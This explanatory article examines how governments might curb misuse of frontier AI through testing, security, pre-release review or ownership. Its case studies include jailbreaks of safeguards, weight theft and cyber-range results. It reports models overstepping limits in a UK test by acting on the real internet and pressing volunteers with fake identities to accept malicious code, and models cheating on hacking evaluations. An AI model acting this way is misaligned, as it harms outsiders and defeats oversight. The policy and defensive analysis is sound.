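# Government participation in frontier AI development as a response to misuse risk

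## What misuse is and how a government can take part in building AI

Government participation in frontier AI development is any direct role the state takes in making, securing, testing or releasing frontier models, from advice to ownership. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single one can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models. Supporters of participation argue that neither the companies nor ordinary regulation may be able to stop criminals, terrorists or hostile states from using them to cause harm. Opponents doubt that governments would do better, and some expect them to do worse.

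A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the company that trained it. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Models offered this way are called hosted models. Other developers publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and change the model. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

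Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes several layers of them. Developers first train the model to refuse. They then add monitors, such as classifiers that estimate how likely an exchange is to lead to harm, and they can restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users. Deleting a dangerous ability from the model would be better, but the paper reports that the technique remains elusive and may impair legitimate uses. The ability therefore stays in the weights, and safeguards only limit access to it. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without monitoring.

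### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means people deliberately using an AI model to cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, without anyone directing it to do harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by who the adversary is. The adversary in misuse is the user, such as a hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which might give its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be wrong. Some cases involve both, since a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company.

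The Google DeepMind definition also requires that the harm go against the developer's wishes. This suits a company guarding its product, but it leaves out harm that the developer commits, or that a government commits through the developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. This definition fits better when a government helps build AI.

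In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this problem, and that good governance is among the things that seem essential to preventing a misuse catastrophe.

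It is hard to say how much misuse already happens. Bengio and colleagues find growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyber operations, though that evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses. There is less evidence on biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon, though this does not show that they would.

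### Four routes to misuse

The most familiar way to misuse a hosted model is to get around its safeguards, which specialists call jailbreaking. For example, an attacker might present a break-in as a routine security test so that the model writes code it would otherwise refuse to write. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and developers distribute them with safeguards that people can consistently bypass. The company hosting the model still has some control, since it can close an account or repair a filter.

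The developer has no such control after a theft. A foreign intelligence service that copies the weights from the developer's servers can run the model on its own computers, for any purpose and for as long as it likes.

A criminal gang often doesn't need to steal a model, because it can download an open-weight one of similar ability and ask it for a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available, is short. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and links them to many misuse incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, measured the gap for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*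 It found that two recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A model that is only a few months behind the frontier can still be much less skilled. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not block offensive work, including help with exploits. But it could not complete the hardest levels of a test built on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and leading US models did far better.

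The last route to misuse is through people who already have legitimate access. An employee could run a copy of a model without safeguards for a paying client, or a security agency could use one against the government's critics. Safeguards do little against people who have the authority to switch them off. This worry became public in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the company's two limits on military use, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the dispute as one over whether the vendor or the state draws the line between lawful and safe use.

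### Five forms of participation

The lightest form of participation is sharing knowledge and testing models. Governments know things about hostile groups that companies do not, and Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that classification will keep this knowledge from companies unless somebody builds channels for sharing it. In testing, state experts probe a company's model and tell the company what they find. UK AISI tests models on 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty and on simulated attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish.

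A government can go further and secure the developer by vetting staff, bringing in counter-intelligence officers and helping to protect the data centres. The rationale is that a company cannot hold off a determined foreign spy service alone.

Under pre-release review, officials examine a model before it reaches customers or the public. The review may be voluntary, as under US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, or officials may have the power to delay or forbid a release.

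A government becomes a developer when it builds models itself or jointly with companies. It might contract with companies, much as defence ministries do with aircraft makers, or set up its own laboratory. Nationalization is full government ownership of the developers or of their frontier work. A minority shareholding falls between building and owning, since it gives the government money and perhaps influence, but not control.

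No form closes every route.

| Form | Getting past safeguards | Stealing weights | Open-weight models | Insiders and the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge and testing | Finds weak safeguards | Warns of likely thieves | Measures the lag, so that defenders can prepare | Little effect |
| Securing the developer | Little effect | The most direct remedy | No effect | Catches company insiders, does not bind the state |
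| Pre-release review | Can hold a model until its safeguards improve | Little effect, since theft can come before release | Can stop a release at home, not abroad | Little effect |
| Joint or public building | State helps decide who gets access | Stronger protection, but a richer target | No effect on models that others publish | Vets staff, but gives the state more to abuse |
| Ownership | State decides access to every model it owns | As for joint or public building | Can end releases by the firms it owns, not by foreign ones | Greatest risk of abuse by the state |

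The risk in the open-weight column is the hardest to address. Kimi K3 came from China, and nothing the US or UK government could do to its own companies would have kept it off the internet. A government acting alone can respond to foreign models mainly by using the diffusion lag to prepare defences. The last column poses a different problem, because heavier forms of participation increase the risk it covers.

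Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, find a similar trade-off when they use their own judgment to rate the risks of whole national strategies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier development. They rate the danger of misuse as high under the government's present light-touch approach and low under a US national project, where one body could apply safeguards and limit the spread of the technology. But they rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as middling under the light-touch approach and high under the project, and the risk of losing control over AI as high under both.

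### How the debate developed

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (April 2024), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok made an early case against government involvement. He argued that governments are poorly suited to managing both misuse and misalignment because they think in election cycles and compete with one another for military advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that regulation often goes wrong but that having none would be worse. His most ambitious proposal was to put all research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, into one United Nations project.

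On June 4, 2024, another former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He considered the theft of model weights almost sufficient reason for such a project by itself, and also cited unvetted employees and the misuse of new means of mass destruction. He presented the project as a prediction more than a recommendation, and did not expect it to require literal nationalization. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's AGI timelines rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

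That August, Cheng and Katzke made a less dramatic forecast, which they called soft nationalization. In it, the state gradually gains control over parts of frontier development without owning the companies.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The program's stated purpose was to reach AGI first, and the recommendation did not mention misuse. From then on, people who wanted the government involved to contain the technology shared the "Manhattan Project" slogan with people who wanted to win a race.

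Misuse became a central concern again after Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

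Anthropic instead gave the model to defenders. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By the time of Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by its own estimate, found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, but the company itself decided to hold it back.

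The head start was brief. UK AISI soon found that a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could complete one of its full attack simulations, and concluded that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Existing Mythos users got a successor, Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later the US government forced both models offline over a suspected jailbreak, and access returned on June 30. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they played.

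Anthropic's restraint helped by giving defenders some weeks to patch, but it could not bind OpenAI or Moonshot, and no law required it. An article in the Cairo Review concluded that a company that withholds a model as too dangerous for ordinary sale has already accepted the main premise of state control. It judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, but that soft nationalization had begun.

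Whether participation can reduce misuse therefore depends heavily on how fast the government acts. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on hacking, a government that takes a year to hire testers or clear an evaluation will be restricting access to a capability that anyone can already download. It also depends on how misuse rules affect the pace of development. Tabarrok expected government control to slow AI progress overall but speed up the most dystopian uses relative to the rest. If strict rules instead sped up development overall, everyone, including the government, would have less time to prepare.

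## Giving companies knowledge, testing and security

The lightest forms of participation can start quickly because they need neither a new law nor a state laboratory. A company keeps building its model, and the government provides what the company cannot easily get elsewhere, such as secret knowledge about weapons, expert testers, or protection against foreign spies.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons queries

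Governments know far more than companies do about nuclear weapons. Much of the information needed to tell a harmless physics question from a step towards a bomb is classified, so an AI company cannot judge on its own which of its model's answers are dangerous. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear arsenal, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it give harmful answers). It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

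Anthropic has described how it and NNSA started building a defence after a year of red-teaming. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

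Cooperating was harder than the technical work. NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other its evidence that the classifier worked. They used invented conversations instead. Anthropic generated harmful and harmless test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

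The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier missed the other 5.2%. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so a test of 300 prompts contained only about 80 harmless ones. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a one in eleven chance of getting through 80 of them without a false alarm, but would raise 30,000 false alarms on a million of them.

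The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

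Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because nobody reviews a conversation the classifier passed as harmless. The 5.2% miss rate comes from artificial prompts, and people working on a real weapons programme would probably disguise their questions more carefully.

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, about 16 months after NNSA's first tests. That is much longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking. The delay did less harm than it might have because the list of indicators describes conversations rather than a particular model, so Anthropic can reuse it for later versions of Claude. Other companies can copy the approach. Anthropic said it would share it through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, though no company has to adopt it.

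Anthropic suggests repeating the partnership in other areas of national security. This would be harder in biology. Governments hold a large share of the world's knowledge about building nuclear weapons, but much of the relevant knowledge about dangerous germs is in universities and published papers, so a government list would add less. The line between legitimate research and weapons work is also less clear in biology.

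The NNSA list is also fairly static. Information about who is currently trying to misuse models goes out of date within weeks, and Hersman's warning about classification applies more strongly to it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing center for AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. A threat fusion center would be a more ambitious version, in which company staff with security clearances would work beside intelligence analysts on the same data. A company could then learn that a hostile group had opened accounts with it, and the agencies could learn what the group had asked the model to do. Sharing those requests would let the state see private conversations, which Anthropic and NNSA took care to avoid.

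### Testing safeguards

CAISI and UK AISI test companies' safeguards under voluntary agreements and report weaknesses privately so that the companies can fix them before anyone else finds them.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI tested each new version of the safeguards.

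By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many warnings. In ordinary use, those warnings would probably have led OpenAI to close the attacker's account. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

CAISI examined a different weakness in ChatGPT Agent, one that put the user at risk. The agent can operate websites and software for its user, and in July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents then worked out an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

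Both institutes also tested the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against jailbreaks, before and after release, and found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company patched some weaknesses individually, but restructured its safeguards after one discovery because a patch would have left similar attacks possible.

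Testers need unusual access to do this well. Anthropic gave them early versions of its safeguards, models with no safeguards at all, internal documents and the live scores that its classifiers assigned to each exchange. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans accounts. Real attackers don't have this access, so some of what the institutes found would have been much harder for them to discover. The access also saves time, which is valuable when a release is weeks away.

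The evidence for these improvements comes largely from the companies, which published their accounts on the same day in September 2025. Neither account gives the share of harmful requests that got through before and after the fixes. Later results suggest that expert attackers can still get past the safeguards. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its testers defeated OpenAI's safeguards against using GPT-5.5 for hacking after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch.

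Six hours of expert effort is still a real obstacle to an amateur, but a minor one to an intelligence service or a well-organised criminal group, the attackers governments worry about most.

### Testing what a model can do

Testers also measure how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. To test hacking ability, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates an attack on a small and weakly defended company. UK AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

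UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. The model started with a connection to the network but no password. UK AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and gave it no further guidance.

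On December 1, 2026, the institute published results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

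The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety policy. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, and Zero Energy tests something close to this.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. Most importantly, the computers had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also unlike most companies' networks because it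 was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the attack could all improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The institute also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do with an open-weight model of the same ability. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC treated the result as a warning to all organisations.

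Two models solved Zero Energy every time on its first use, so it can no longer show whether a later model is more capable than those two, except by speed and cost. If each range takes five months to build and lasts for one round of testing, testers will often be without a useful one.

### When testing goes wrong

Testing a dangerous model without its safeguards can itself cause harm. On July 25, 2026, UK AISI began a routine evaluation in which models had to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the models live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and disabled their safeguards against hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), it told the models which networks they could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

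In 10 of the 122 runs, models took unauthorised actions on the real internet, according to *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 recorded events and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's volunteers to accept the code. A volunteer noticed the malicious code and rejected it.

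UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. By then the models had been running for up to three days. The incident was closer to misalignment than to misuse, since no person directed the models to attack outsiders. But the evaluation was meant to measure misuse, and the government had decided to remove safeguards and allow internet access. The institute has since changed the security of its testing systems, and said in October that work remained.

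Models can also distort test results by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Officials who see only a final score may therefore misjudge a model, so testers also have to read through what it did during the test.

Testing depends mainly on the developer's consent. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let UK AISI test its new models. OpenAI did give the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But all three models in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve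 Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) says only that the institute expects to test other developers' models.

A partial refusal can be harder to spot than an open one. A developer might provide the model only a few days before launch, or withhold the version without safeguards. The institute could still publish a report, but finding no problems would be much weaker evidence that none exist. A government that relies on voluntary testing should ask for the terms of access along with the results.

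### Protecting the weights

Good safeguards do nothing against someone who has stolen the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that people usually use to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
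|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a company insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking group on a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state hacking group on one of its highest priorities | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that SL5, the highest security level, was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community. A company can buy better locks and software, but it cannot easily find out how foreign intelligence services operate, because much of that knowledge is classified. It also has no access to the government records that investigators use to vet people for secret work. At SL5, a developer also has to consider whether someone tampered with its chips before they arrived, and few companies could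 find that out alone.

A government could start by privately briefing the company on which foreign groups are interested in it and how they usually get in. Officials could then vet the employees who have access to the weights. With the company's agreement, government hackers could also try to steal the weights and report how far they got. This is one of the few ways to find a weakness before an enemy does. A real theft may leave no trace, and the developer might learn of it only when an intelligence agency finds the model in foreign hands.

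Developers have improved their security, but it is difficult for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale because companies usually publish lists of measures, while the scale's levels are defined by the type of attacker. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had more than 100 controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers but not the most sophisticated state operations, so its aim was closest to SL3.

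OpenAI tightened its defences in August 2026 after AI agents broke into its research environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI's AI systems now examine almost all security alerts before human analysts see them, and that its models search the company's network for ways in. People remain responsible for high-impact decisions. An AI agent already working inside a company's network resembles a human insider, one of the threats SL3 is supposed to stop. The breach gives little reason to think OpenAI had reached SL4, though it does not show that anyone could have taken the weights.

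The Zero Energy results also suggest that an assumption behind RAND's scale may not hold, namely that a more capable attack requires more people and more money. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network for a median cost of $168, less than the budget RAND gives an amateur. A leading developer's systems are surely better defended than Zero Energy, which had no active defenders. Even so, a criminal group with such a model could plausibly do some of what only a state could do in 2024, and a developer that has not changed its defences since then may now rank lower on the scale.

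Cooperation gives attackers more targets, because testers may hold documents that describe a developer's safeguards and their weaknesses, and they run models without safeguards on their own systems. A government that receives secrets from developers has to protect them at least as well as the developers do. In 2026 UK AISI's engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for errors in a test copy of the institute's research platform. UK AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one in its cloud environment that let an attacker impersonate other users.

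### Models that the government cannot reach

This help reaches only developers who want it, and it does little about open-weight models. UK AISI can download and test an open-weight model like anyone else, but the developer cannot use its findings to fix copies that people already have.

Some research might make open models safer before release. In October 2026, UK AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that the removal was effective and did little damage to other abilities, but that further training might undo it. The method also helps only if developers choose to use it.

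Attackers are already taking advantage of this gap. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A better safeguard on Claude or ChatGPT would not stop someone who uses an open model, but it might help against resold access if the developer can identify the resellers' accounts.

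Open models may fall further behind the frontier than they have so far, but a government would be unwise to count on it. UK AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether future open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Giving defenders early access

Supporters of the lighter forms of government participation reply that a government does not need to control every model if it can make the targets harder to attack. Once a software flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it, whether they use a hosted, stolen or open-weight model. The same reasoning supports giving defenders early access to the most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing.

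OpenAI has similarly given selected defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work. It also helped to found Patch the Planet, a programme that offers its tools to open-source maintainers. According to CyberMaterial, the programme found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes in its first week.

Wider evidence also suggests that AI is helping people find and repair flaws. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in October 2026. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave this figure in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He added that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. At the time, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

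Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, is less optimistic. In September he argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders and that attacks would probably grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the system it is attacking, while a hospital cannot let an agent change the software on its wards without careful checks.

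Another difficulty is that early access is most useful for finding unknown flaws, but many organisations have not dealt with the known ones. The attacks that the NCSC described in November used no new weaknesses. A fix published by the Linux developers does not protect a company that fails to install it, and may even put that company at greater risk, since attackers can study the fix to work out what the flaw was.

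A government can do more than an AI company to get vulnerable systems fixed. It can repair its own systems and help hospitals, water companies and local authorities that have few security staff. It may also have the legal power to make operators of critical services install updates. These measures would be worthwhile whatever happened to frontier models, and they don't need the developers' cooperation.

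Defence works less well outside computing. Engineers can repair a software flaw in days, but they have no equivalent repair for the human body's vulnerability to a new disease. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better detection of outbreaks take months or years to put in place. For biological weapons, restricting access to the most capable models therefore matters more, and the weaknesses of voluntary testing are more serious.

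Early access also helps defenders only while other people have to wait. Anthropic voluntarily gave defenders nine weeks with Mythos Preview, but a government that wants to guarantee them a head start needs some way to delay a release.

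## Reviewing models before release: the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the United States tried two ways of controlling the release of AI models. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the models best at hacking. The order gave officials time to examine a model before release but no power to block it. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released. The department had no settled procedure for deciding when to use export controls in this way.

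### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

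Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask during development whether its model counts as covered. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The government's 30 days therefore come before the defenders' head start, which is followed by the public release. If a developer finished a model on September 1 and officials used the whole period, banks and hospitals would get it on October 1 at the earliest. Open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking by four to seven months, so the government's period alone could use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lag. Agencies can spend the month finding flaws in their own systems while other defenders wait for access.

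An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which would have taken up most of a four-month lag. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, industry boosters who feared that delays would slow American development did much to shape the order. Their influence probably explains the cut to 30 days.

To help fix the software flaws that models find, the order also directed the Treasury, NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry within 30 days. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm reported ones and decide which patches to distribute first. CISA was also to help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

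The order rules out using the review to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NSA can decide that a model is covered, but that decision does not let anyone block the model's release. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer that thinks NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal, though it can stop taking part.

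The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the period is too short. It adds that federal systems would accumulate sensitive details about models and threats, which would attract attackers. The order also provided no dedicated funding, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

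The definition of a covered frontier model is narrow because the benchmark measures only hacking. It would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers, even though restricting access matters most in biology.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, more than seven weeks before the voluntary framework was due, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Officials had told the company they would use this launch to try out the order, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

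Within days, researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). About a day of hurried calls followed.

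At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

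The two sides disagree about what led to this. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" was to blame because the company had not taken the request for fixes seriously enough. Another source said Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings. Officials also said the company had told them its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to this source, officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

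The disagreement about the jailbreak itself is more important. Fox Business reported that officials were concerned that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to reach the full hacking abilities of the more dangerous model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws Anthropic had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known.

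Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can check the claim. CyberScoop also wrote that the abilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. Six weeks after the shutdown, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had validated the government's side.

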